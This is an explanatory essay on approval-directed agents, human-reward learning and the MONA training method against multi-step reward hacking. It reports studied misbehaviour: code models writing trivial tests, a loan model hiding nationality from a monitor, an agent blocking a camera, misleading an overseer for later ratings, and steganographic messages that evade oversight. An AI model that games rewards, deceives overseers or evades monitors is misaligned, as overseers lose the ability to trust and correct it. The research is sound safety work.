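Suppose the tenant's deposit is $1,000. If the chatbot writes to the landlord at once, the tenant has a 50% chance of getting the money back. If it first spends $50 on collecting evidence, the chance rises to 80%. The reward is money received minus money spent, and γ is 1. Writing at once then has an action value of $500, and collecting evidence first has an action value of $800 − $50, or $750.

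A return-maximising system can discover by trial and error that collecting evidence helps, even if nobody knew this in advance. Over many cases it tries both collecting evidence and writing at once, and the learning algorithm credits the evidence with the refunds that follow. An approval-directed system collects the evidence only if the overseer expects it to help. If he thinks it wastes $50, the system writes at once in every case, however many refunds that loses.

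*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes the same trade-off for people who teach a system by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Learning is much simpler when the discount factor γ is 0, because the system only has to predict the trainer's immediate feedback. But the feedback then teaches the system what to do in each situation without teaching it the goal, so the trainer has to micromanage. If something blocks the usual route to the goal, a system that has learned only the approved moves gets stuck, while one that has learned where the goal is can look for another route.

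### When the two objectives agree

The two kinds of system choose the same actions if approval equals the optimal action value. If an overseer rates writing immediately at 500 and collecting evidence at 750, he has already counted the later refund, so the action he rates highest also has the highest expected return. Uesato and colleagues assume only that approval ranks the actions correctly, so ratings on another scale, such as 0.6 and 0.9, would work equally well.

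The equivalence also runs the other way, because any set of approval ratings is the optimal action-value function for some reward. An action value is the reward for the current step plus γ times the best action value available at the next one. Substituting approval for the action values and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a, s′) = approval(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of approval(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation. Once the chatbot has the evidence, writing to the landlord has an approval of 800. The reward for collecting the evidence is therefore 750 − 800 = −50, which is what it cost.

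If approval accurately reflects an action's long-run consequences, a system trained on it may need to work out those consequences to predict its ratings, much as a return-maximiser would. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted reasoning. It does mean that the overseer, not the system, supplies the estimate of the future used in training, and that the system's objective gives it no credit for changing later ratings.

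### Adding up approvals

If approval already includes the future, adding up approvals counts the future more than once. Suppose the chatbot has the evidence it needs. It could send the decisive letter, which has an approval of 800, or first send a harmless courtesy note, which also has an approval of 800 because the letter can still follow. The letter alone gives a total of 800, while ten notes followed by the letter give 8,800. A system that maximised the sum would therefore keep sending notes and never finish the case.

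Knox and Stone found a similar problem with real trainers. They took models of the feedback that 19 people had given while teaching a simulated car to drive out of a valley, then trained a new system on each model at a range of discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 systems ended with the worst possible performance, although they collected more predicted reward than with γ at 0. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem. People tend to give more reward than punishment, so some loop of actions often earns a net reward. A system that sums rewards can keep repeating the loop, since reaching the goal would end the episode and stop the rewards. At a γ of 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step adds up to about 50 in discounted reward, which may be more than the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

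Those trainers had taught a system with γ at 0, and they might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. So in a second experiment, Knox and Stone had 42 people each teach a simulated robot with one of five discount factors to cross a grid. Performance again fell as γ rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created positive circuits. In a third experiment, reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, and rewards continued. Performance was generally high at every discount factor below 1. This change helped less when the algorithm mainly updated its estimates for places near the robot, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do.

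Adding up approvals also gives a system a reason to influence the overseer. Uesato and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction and gradually makes the user easier to satisfy. Suppose a misleading progress report would get a rating of 7 and an honest one would get 8, but the misleading report would lead the overseer to rate the next 20 actions at 9 instead of 8. The total is 187 with the misleading report and 168 with the honest one, so a system that maximises the sum misleads the overseer. A system that maximises each rating separately has no reason to accept a lower rating now for higher ratings later. *MONA* (2025) bases a training method on this difference, in which the system optimises only for the short term but the overseer considers long-term effects when approving actions.

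Even with γ at 0, an action can raise its own rating. To address this, Uesato and colleagues propose *decoupled approval*, in which the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. If the action it carries out adds a fixed bonus to the rating, every action the system might have asked about gets the same bonus, so on average the bonus favours none of them. They prove this for bonuses of this kind and acknowledge that many realistic forms of interference are different.

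### What people's comparisons measure

Comparisons, like ratings, raise the question of whether the judge has already accounted for future consequences. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short clips, assuming that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the *partial return* and doubt that people judge clips that way. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a speeding car heading for a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the second, a speeding car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash hasn't happened yet in the first, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer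 the second.

They propose that people judge how good the decisions were. An action's *advantage* is its action value less that of the best action available:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − max over a′ of Q*(s, a′)

The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. For the tenant, collecting evidence has an advantage of 0 and writing at once has one of −250. A clip's total advantage then replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. When each action's outcome is certain, a clip's total advantage is its partial return plus the change in the value of the situation from start to end, so the car's escape counts in favour of the second clip. When outcomes depend on luck, as with a lottery ticket, buying the ticket has the same advantage whether or not it wins, but its partial return is higher if it wins.

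Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, after teaching them a delivery game in which a van earns money for reaching its destination and loses money for hitting a sheep. The average loss in predicting the preferences was 0.57 for the advantage model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the advantage model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's situation improved more, which is more direct evidence that they look beyond partial return.

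Both models always led to near-optimal policies when there were about 180 preferences or more. With fewer, the advantage model did so more often. The advantage model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues chose a game where the best move is often hard to see. But they had also taught people the rules and the value of everything in the game. Someone who judges a chatbot's replies has no such training and may have little idea how the conversation will continue.

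### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge advantage and developers treat the fitted scores as rewards, training adds up a quantity that already accounts for future rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that this doesn't change the best policy if the scores are exactly right. The best action in every situation has an advantage of 0, so the best possible total is also 0, and a system reaches it by taking the best action every time. The courtesy notes that scored 800 each as action values now score 0. The choice of γ also no longer affects which policy is best.

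Fitted scores are never exactly right. For replies, and for clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every score also fits the comparisons equally well. This constant is harmless when training treats each reply separately, but it can matter when cases vary in length. Suppose settling the tenant's case has a true advantage of 0 and sending another reminder has an advantage of −5, but both fitted scores are 10 too high, at 10 and 5. A system that takes the highest-scoring action settles, but one that maximises the sum keeps sending reminders, because each one adds 5 and it can still settle later.

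Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the scores in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks with simulated preferences. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the best policy for the task ever finishes. They also found that including clips that run past the end of the task, where every further step earns 0, partly fixes the problem by moving the best score in each situation closer to 0. But if the scores are advantages, taking the highest-scoring action is simpler because it doesn't require adding them up.

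Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. The usual training method treats each reply as a complete episode, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the scores are rewards, this ignores the rest of the conversation, and Knox and colleagues find no explanation for the choice. If the scores are advantages, each one already accounts for what comes later, so the method is correct and an ordinary chatbot is already close to an approval-directed agent.

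That doesn't establish how people judge chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that later work derived the main method for fine-tuning language models from either assumption, so the method's success doesn't show which is correct. It also describes contrastive preference learning, which trains a policy directly from comparisons, without re-estimating the optimal action values each time the reward model changes. Partial return remains attractive because it simplifies reward learning.

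### Whether mistakes do less harm

Christiano expects approval-directed systems to fail gracefully. If the overseer gives actions only superficial attention, the system does mediocre work and people soon notice. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, may have a reason to hide the problem. In another Arbital essay, he describes a wide range of acceptable behaviour around the ideal. Even a poor model of a person should predict that the person wouldn't approve of being killed. A system within that range would also ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, and Christiano expects this to correct its other mistakes over time.

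Knox and Stone's car experiment gives this some support. With the same feedback, the system performed as badly as possible when it added the feedback up and much better when it used only the immediate feedback. In a comment on the crater argument, Ryan Carey objects that it may hold for actions like those people normally take, but that a system searching for the highest-rated action is likely to find extreme ones that nobody foresaw. The car had little opportunity to do so because it could only accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, but a chatbot that can write any letter has a great deal.

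The harm also depends on the kind of mistake the overseer makes. A careless overseer might lead the AI to write a vague letter to the landlord, but one who firmly believes that threats work would lead it to write a threatening letter every time.

### Changing the goal and the overseer

Christiano's second argument is that a system with the wrong goal might never correct it, whereas an approval-directed system commits to very little in advance. In an unforeseen situation, it does what the overseer most approves of, which may include repairing its own design. The overseer also decides whether it should remain approval-directed, by approving or disapproving of changes to how it makes decisions.

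This works only if the system's estimate of approval is updated when the overseer's views change. If developers train a predictor in January and the overseer stops approving of threatening letters in March, the chatbot will keep writing them to landlords until the predictor is retrained. An accurate predictor would at least give a low rating to resisting the retraining. But the overseer might approve of something irreversible, such as giving his role to someone with worse judgement, and the system would then do it.

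Christiano also wants to improve the overseer over time, starting with simple systems and simple overseers and gradually making both more capable. A chatbot could advise the overseer, help define a better one, or eventually oversee its own successor. For this to work, each overseer must approve of the next and be able to recognise a real improvement. Christiano prefers gradual changes because they are easier to predict. He also worries that someone who reflected for a very long time might come to care about different things, and he thinks a few hours of reflection at a desk is much safer. The proposal is plausible, but his essay does not test it, and an error by an early overseer could affect the choice of every later one.

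### The overseer as a ceiling

Approval-directed decisions are limited by the system's ability or the overseer's, whichever is lower, as Christiano acknowledges in his Arbital essay. In chess, an approval-directed system plays moves that look good to the overseer, while a system trained on wins can play moves that nobody understands.

Christiano has several replies. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one overseer can direct many systems and "spend" far more time on each decision than he really has. His hypothetical self can also have powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. The overseer can rate small steps in the system's reasoning, such as which lines of a chess game to explore, and many good steps may add up to a decision he couldn't have made himself. He also doesn't need to be as fast as the system. In his Arbital essay on the crater, Christiano thinks it would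 be fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that the system made in seconds.

These replies address the overseer's lack of time better than his lack of knowledge. Even with extra hours, he can't learn whether evidence persuades landlords if nobody has tried it. He could find out by waiting until the case ends before rating each action, but the system could then gain from a series of actions that made the ending look better than it was. Setting γ to 0 wouldn't prevent this, because the overseer's ratings of earlier actions would already depend on how the case seemed to end.

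How much performance a system loses by relying on the overseer's foresight depends on the task. It loses a lot in chess, where anyone can check who won and the system can play millions of games. It loses much less when recommending a public policy whose effects take decades to appear, because training can't wait for the results and someone has to predict them whichever objective developers use.

### Goals inside the system

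A system might also pursue goals of its own in order to predict approval. It would be internally goal-directed if, for example, it gathered information or planned a long calculation to work out what the overseer would say. Christiano proposes applying the same rule to internal decisions, so that the system performs a calculation because the overseer would approve of performing it. He thinks this could be safer than only maximising ratings, since the overseer wouldn't approve of the system searching for errors in his judgement. The rule can't cover every operation, because checking for approval itself requires computation, so at the lowest level the system follows its program, as a goal-directed system does.

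This answer works best if developers can see and rate the internal steps. Ordinary training selects a network mainly for its outputs and leaves open how it produces them. Christiano's essay warns that a system selected because it earned approval in tests may not seek approval elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for reproduction without making them reliably maximise it. He calls the question of internal goals probably the most important one for further research and guesses that the answer will depend on how AI develops. He later became more optimistic that training on approval could produce approval-directed systems.

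In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano reports a related objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. A system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises some quantity, and get the quantity slightly wrong. It could then choose a disastrous action because that action scores highest. Suppose every letter the overseer approved was honest and helped to recover a deposit. His ratings would fit the rule "approve honest letters that help" and the rule "approve whatever recovers the deposit" equally well, but forging the inventory would score well only under the second.

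Christiano is not persuaded, because predicting that people would approve of their own deaths looks absurd to a human. He thinks the real question is how hard it is for a machine to notice such an error. His reply is convincing for murder and probably for forgery, since a system with general knowledge of people should know how they would react. It is weaker for unfamiliar actions whose harm the overseer would recognise only after long thought, which are the actions Carey's objection concerns. As a safeguard against deep misunderstandings, Christiano proposes that the overseer approve of being consulted, but the chatbot will consult the overseer only if it predicts a higher rating for asking than for going ahead.

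## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Christiano described approval-directed agents in essays but did not build one. Researchers at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). They tested it on language models and on a small simulated grid, and presented the work in *MONA* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

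The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where a system earns a high return from a strategy its designers would reject, and the strategy works only because at least two of its steps combine. Suppose the tenant's chatbot writes the checklist that the overseer later uses to grade its letters. It could write an easy checklist and then send careless letters that satisfy it. Writing an easy checklist would earn nothing by itself, and the careless letters would fail a strict one.

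Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward, which works only if someone can notice the hack. MONA doesn't require the overseer to detect the hack, because it removes the part of training that would reward a hack's first step for increasing the reward from its second.

### The two reward terms

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system picks the action a in situation s that maximises

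r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the next situation and V(s′) is the total reward it can expect from there on. MONA replaces the second term with a judgement by the overseer:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The *instantaneous reward*, r_I, is the reward the task gives for the current step. The *non-myopic approval*, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

In the deposit case, collecting evidence costs 50, so its r_I is −50. Its r_A is 800 if the overseer foresees that the evidence will make a refund more likely. The total is 750, the same value a return-maximising system would learn from experience.

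As with approval-directed agents, all the foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer. A developer can implement this method with standard software by cutting each recorded episode into single steps, adding the overseer's approval to each step's reward, then training as usual.

Approval can come from people's scores or comparisons, a reward model, a hand-written formula or an AI judge that applies written principles. The system can also explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives the system more opportunity to mislead the overseer. The approval must not depend on the action's actual consequences.

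### A two-step example

Suppose a system has to write a program, and there is no ready-made way to check the result. In the first step, it writes tests that the program should pass, and the overseer rates them. In the second step, it writes the program and earns a reward for passing the tests. Careful tests cover the whole problem and are hard to pass, while weak tests check a single easy case.

| | Approval of the tests | Later reward for the program | Sum |
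|---|---|---|---|
| Careful tests | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Weak tests | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

A system that maximises the sum writes weak tests. Under MONA, the first step earns only the approval, so the system writes careful tests, which earn 0.8, rather than weak ones, which earn 0.7. It then writes the best program it can for those tests and earns 0.5. Its measured total is lower than it would be with weak tests, but its program is more likely to work.

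This happens if the overseer has any reason to rate the weak tests slightly lower, even a vague sense that they look thin. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick. With summed rewards, the overseer would have to rate the weak tests more than 0.5 below the careful ones to cancel what they gain later. Discounting would help only if it were severe, because the sum favours weak tests at any discount factor above 0.2.

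The order of the ratings still matters. If the overseer rated the weak tests at 0.81, MONA would favour them too.

### What the theorem rules out

The researchers state this argument as a theorem about *control incentives*. A system has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each action, situation or reward to whatever it affects. A system has a control incentive over an item exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that item, to a reward that counts towards its objective.

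In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts and each later situation lies on a path to one of those rewards, so the system has a control incentive over all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, only the current r_I and r_A count, and no arrow runs from later events back to them. By the theorem, the system therefore has a control incentive over the current situation and the two current rewards, but not over anything later.

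The proof takes only a few lines given the diagram, so the theorem applies to real training only to the extent that the diagram describes it accurately. The diagram assumes that approval doesn't depend on later events. The agent also still has an incentive to raise its current approval, including by making a bad action look good.

### Tests that are too easy

The coding experiment followed the two steps of the example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, read a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote code, which was scored on the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for being valid and correct. Its instructions did not specify how much of the problem the tests should cover.

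The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with separate tests to measure whether the code really worked. They ran each method ten times. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this unusual prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

After about 500 training steps, the system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on code that returned a constant value. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on the separate tests. The MONA system, whose code for the sorting problem did sort the list, earned a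 lower reward but did better on the separate tests.

Both systems received the same scores for both steps, and both tried the trick during training. Many developers already score a system's intermediate steps, hoping to encourage a sound process, but that was not enough here. Scoring the tests protected against hacking only when the score for the code didn't also count toward the tests.

The relative weight of the scores may also have mattered. The test score counted only a tenth as much as the code score, so in ordinary training a system could come out ahead by giving up its entire test score for a gain of just over 0.1 on the code. A heavier weight might have reduced the hacking, though a trivial but correct test loses little at any weight. Under MONA, the weight can't change which tests score best, because the code score doesn't count toward the reward for writing tests.

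It is still unclear why MONA avoided trivial tests. Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety podcast, told David Lindner, one of the researchers, in an interview that if the judge checks only whether the tests are correct, trivial tests should score as well as careful ones. Lindner answered that equal scores wouldn't push the system towards trivial tests, and that it doesn't start out inclined to write them. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write.

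Lindner thinks the main reason is that the AI judge probably also favoured fuller tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considers this a fair imitation of a person who can't evaluate tests properly but would find it odd to see the same one ten times. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result therefore supports MONA for overseers who have at least a slight preference for the honest first step, but is weaker evidence for those who have none.

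### Loan decisions with a monitor

In the second experiment, Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a monitor, another copy of Gemini, read each summary and penalised any mention or hint of nationality. But they built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

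Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass information about nationality from the summary to the decision in a form the monitor didn't detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed the nationality on each application and left everything else the same, including the right answer. The system's score fell sharply. The MONA system scored close to 0.4 in both conditions, so its decisions did not depend on nationality. The pattern held across five runs of each method.

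In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so training rewarded the system for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same, and the ordinary system still kept nationality out of the open text. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before this training. If so, removing the penalty would not have made the system's reasoning more open.

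They also checked whether the hack took more than one step by having an untrained copy of Gemini decide from the summaries. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did about as well as the trained system, so the hack depended little on coordination between the two steps. By the end, the trained system did much better, which suggests it had learned to write and read the summaries in matching ways.

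The researchers call the result of a third language-model task inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in exactly half of them. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at a very low price. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but ended up bidding to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect that the long episodes and the simultaneous training of two agents made coordination harder to learn.

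### The blocked camera

Both of the successful language-model tasks have only two steps. To study longer hacks, the researchers used Camera Dropbox, a toy world in which an agent moves around a four-by-four grid for up to 50 steps. The agent's job is to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in.

Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the return, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 6 steps and this longer one takes 20, the returns are 0.94 and 1.80.

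The researchers based the approval on how much each position would be worth to an agent that always behaved as intended, counting a second box as −1. With this approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box. Agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera.

The researchers then added random noise to the approval to simulate an overseer with poorer foresight. This made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with a lot of noise they could find a longer horizon at which the agent did the task well without hacking. An agent trained with no approval needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it was better at avoiding the hack than one trained with very noisy approval.

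MONA might have worked only because its agents never came across the hack. To test this, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. It abandoned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent that started from scratch.

### Approval learned from data

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an exact solution to the task, which no real overseer would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test what happens without such a solution. In the data Google DeepMind had released, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with hacking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the training runs behind these figures, so they confirm the published contrast but don't independently replicate it.

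Heath then replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers. One predicted the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The difference between the two probabilities served as the approval. In the best of these pilot runs, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

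That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. The agent had hardly learned to push one box into a hole, so it had little chance to learn to block a camera first. As Heath acknowledges, this may be why it didn't hack. Longer training could produce an agent that does the task properly or one that hacks.

This kind of approval also has a problem that more training wouldn't solve. MONA was attractive mainly because it didn't require the overseer to recognise hacking, but the second classifier learns from examples that someone has labelled as hacking, so the overseer must already be able to recognise it.

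### When approval depends on outcomes

Predicting the future is hard, so a developer may prefer to compute approval from what happens next. The researchers tried this on the loan task. After each summary, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. Because the frozen copy did not learn, the model still trained on one step at a time and could not learn to coordinate its summaries with its later decisions.

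Hacking still returned. The frozen copy's decisions responded to information about nationality in the summaries, and using that information led to better scores, so training favoured summaries that included it. Changing the applicants' nationality changed the decisions.

This kind of approval breaks the assumption behind the theorem, because a path now runs from the summary through the frozen copy's decision and score to the approval. In the coding example, the approval would become the score of a frozen programmer. If that programmer did as well as the trained one, weak tests would get an approval of 1.0 and careful ones 0.5, so MONA would choose the weak tests.

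*MONA* describes several ways to produce approval, ranging from those that depend least on outcomes to those that depend on them completely. Suppose the overseer is rating a letter to the landlord. Most cautiously, he could ask whether the letter would help if he had to finish the case himself, which rules out any letter useful only to someone with more skill. A less restrictive method is to estimate the letter's value if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next. The researchers used this kind of approval in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The overseer could also consult a stronger predictor, but he would then have to consider what its forecasts leave out.

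Other methods use an observed outcome as the rating. The overseer could finish the case himself, in reality or in an accurate simulator. This protects against any hack he would be very unlikely to carry out, but the letter might lead him to complete one without realising it. If the system finishes the case in a simulator instead, this rules out only hacks that exploit something the simulator lacks. At the far end of this range, the system finishes the real case and the overseer passes the final reward back to every letter, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect measured reward to rise and safety to fall along the range, but they leave a detailed comparison to later work.

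Letting the overseer see a little of what an action leads to may be harmless. In the online discussion of *MONA*, one reply recommends that when a system uses a computer to book a restaurant table, the overseer should see the page that opens after each click, because this seems safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. Without seeing that page, an inattentive overseer who approved a click on the menu could still approve going back at the next step, so the system would be inefficient but useful.

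### Choosing how far ahead to optimise

A developer can choose a horizon anywhere from one step to the whole episode. Training adds up the task's rewards within that horizon and relies on approval for everything after it. A one-step horizon makes this close to ordinary preference training for chatbots, while a horizon as long as the episode makes it ordinary reinforcement learning.

A fixed horizon has a sharper cutoff than a discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for 12% of its value, but with a five-step horizon it doesn't count directly.

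In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally made agents better at the task and more likely to hack. When the researchers changed the boxes so that the agent needed two or three of them to block the camera, agents could have longer horizons without hacking. To use a longer horizon safely, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest hack takes. Nobody knows that for a real task, so the developer has to choose a cautiously short horizon.

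Giving up some safety for a longer horizon doesn't always improve performance. The researchers construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The short-sighted agent happens to take the better path because that path also looks better at first.

Rewards beyond the horizon can also affect the system's choices indirectly. Suppose the horizon is two steps. The system's choice at step 1 takes into account the rewards at steps 1 and 2, but it also depends on what the system will do at step 2. Training shaped that later action using the rewards at steps 2 and 3, so the reward at step 3 can influence the choice at step 1. This indirect effect doesn't occur with a horizon of one step.

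The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. A developer could treat each sentence, each letter or a whole week's work on the tenant's case as a single step. A larger step can contain an entire hack, and MONA offers no protection against hacks within a single step. The researchers recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than one in which the system could do unacceptable harm. They concede that this step might be very short for a system far more capable than people, and nobody knows how short.

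### Single-step hacks and lost strategies

In the coding experiment, the system could hack the reward in a single step by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. It sometimes did, and the researchers discouraged this with the penalty on long code, not with MONA. MONA also would not stop sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

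The researchers argue that single-step hacks are easier to catch because a system has fewer options in one step and can't first move into circumstances that people have never seen and then exploit their confusion. This is a reasonable argument for small steps, but it relies on a judgement about what overseers find easy, which the experiments didn't test.

Filan raised a deeper objection with Lindner, crediting it to a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. An overseer who rates an action by its long-term effects has to predict them, and he can be wrong. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves of the first paragraph because he expects the book to sell well. If the book he expects is propaganda for AI and he doesn't realise it, his approval rewards the first step of a plan he would reject, even if no later reward is passed back to that step.

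Earlier in the interview, Lindner conceded that a superhuman system might find ways to make a bad plan look good. He argued that the first step of a hack has to look at least as good as the first step of a plan people understand, and that most hacks look strange at the start. MONA also doesn't reward the system for the later results of a hack, so training doesn't push it to search for hacks that look good. That makes such plans less likely, but training could still reward one if the system came across it.

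MONA also does not solve the problem of goals inside the system. A network that acquired goals in earlier training might choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later.

The other drawback is performance, although in principle MONA can do better than the people it learns from. The researchers prove that if approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the current step, the MONA policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. Suppose a lawyer always writes to landlords at once, which is worth $500 to the tenant. If her approval correctly reflects that a letter backed by evidence is worth $800, the system will spend $50 on evidence first and net $750, although the lawyer never does this herself.

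As with approval-directed agents, perfectly accurate approval leads to the policy that is best according to the reward the developer wrote down. In Camera Dropbox that policy blocks the camera, so perfectly accurate approval would teach the hack. The researchers avoided this by basing approval on the intended behaviour. MONA is safe to the extent that the overseer's foresight leaves out strategies he would reject, but the same gaps also exclude good strategies he wouldn't think of. For example, MONA would have had difficulty learning a move from the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder in a game AlphaGo went on to win.

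In 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised better monitoring first, because they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious damage. But they warned against using a monitor's output as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning, since a capable system may learn to escape detection instead of changing its behaviour. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They suggested that MONA could be worth its drawbacks sooner for a property where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some.

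## When the overseer is more capable than the system it judges

Approval-directed agents and MONA both depend on the overseer's foresight, so a better overseer should improve either. Christiano examines the most favourable case, in which the overseer is smarter than the system and already makes good decisions. The system acts, the overseer reads a transcript and gives a reward between 0 and 1, and training raises the reward. The overseer can spend as long as he likes on each transcript and use any available tools. He must choose the rewards so that the system earns the most by making good decisions itself. Christiano calls this the *reward engineering problem*, a name he borrows from the researcher Daniel Dewey.

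Christiano considers three solutions. The overseer can rate the system's behaviour or compare it with an alternative. He can instead do the task himself and have the system imitate him. Or developers can infer the overseer's apparent goal from his behaviour and use that as the reward, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. All three have problems, often because a smarter overseer may still know less than the system about how it produced a particular output.

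### The copied picture

Suppose someone asks the system for an original picture, and it makes small changes to an existing one. To rule out copying, the overseer has to consider every picture the system could have used, even though the system needs only one to copy. If a careful side-by-side comparison takes one second, checking a million pictures takes nearly 12 days. A smarter overseer may compare pictures faster, but still lacks the system's information about which one to check.

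Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the same example with a plagiarized novel. A simple rewriting scheme could hide the copying from a text search, although anyone who saw the two books together would notice it. Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, so an overseer can miss them even if it is more intelligent than the system it judges.

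They also describe a case in which no amount of searching would help. A system that draws cats could hide a message in the least significant bits of the image, which would normally be random. If it encrypts the message with the recipient's public key, an overseer without the private key has no practical way to tell the message from noise. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) points out that even a system less intelligent than a person might have this advantage, since detecting a hidden message can take exponentially longer than writing it.

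Good work can be hard to recognise too. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes a system that solves a Sudoku puzzle and submits part of the solution. The overseer can also solve the puzzle, but most of the solutions he finds don't match the system's entries, so he can't use them to tell whether those entries belong to a valid solution. He may therefore withhold a reward that the system has earned.

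### What the overseer has to know

jessicat states the condition for reliable oversight precisely. Let U(y) be the true value of output y and B(y) the overseer's rating of it. Training on the rating is as good as training on the true value if the system can't predict any error in the rating. For every output y, this means

E[ B(y) | what the system knows ] = E[ U(y) | what the system knows ]

Individual ratings can be wrong, but as long as the system can't tell in advance which ones will be too high, the output with the highest expected rating is also the one with the highest expected value.

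A rating can be right on average and still fail this test. Suppose 90% of polished pictures are originals worth 1 and 10% are copies worth 0. An overseer who can't tell them apart rates each one 0.9, which is correct given what he knows. But the system has information about whether it copied. If its best original is rough and would earn 0.6, it gets a higher rating by copying. As copies become more common, the overseer has to lower his rating of every polished picture, which also penalises systems that draw good originals.

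Christiano calls the missing requirement *informed oversight*, meaning that the overseer has all the information the system has that bears on whether its action is good. The overseer doesn't have to understand everything about the system. Christiano's example is linear regression, a standard way to fit a straight line to data, which probably has no information its user lacks, even though the user would struggle to choose the best line by hand. But informed oversight does require more than intelligence. According to Taylor et al., training on approval assumes that a smarter agent with time to think can adequately oversee a simpler one, and the copied novel shows that this assumption can fail.

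### Rejecting what the overseer can't understand

An overseer could protect himself by giving low ratings to actions whose merits he can't see. Christiano objects that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. After training on thousands of deposit cases, a chatbot might learn that letters with a certain structure tend to get refunds, although nobody can explain why. An overseer who rejects such letters makes the chatbot less useful, and a developer with a less cautious overseer would have a better product.

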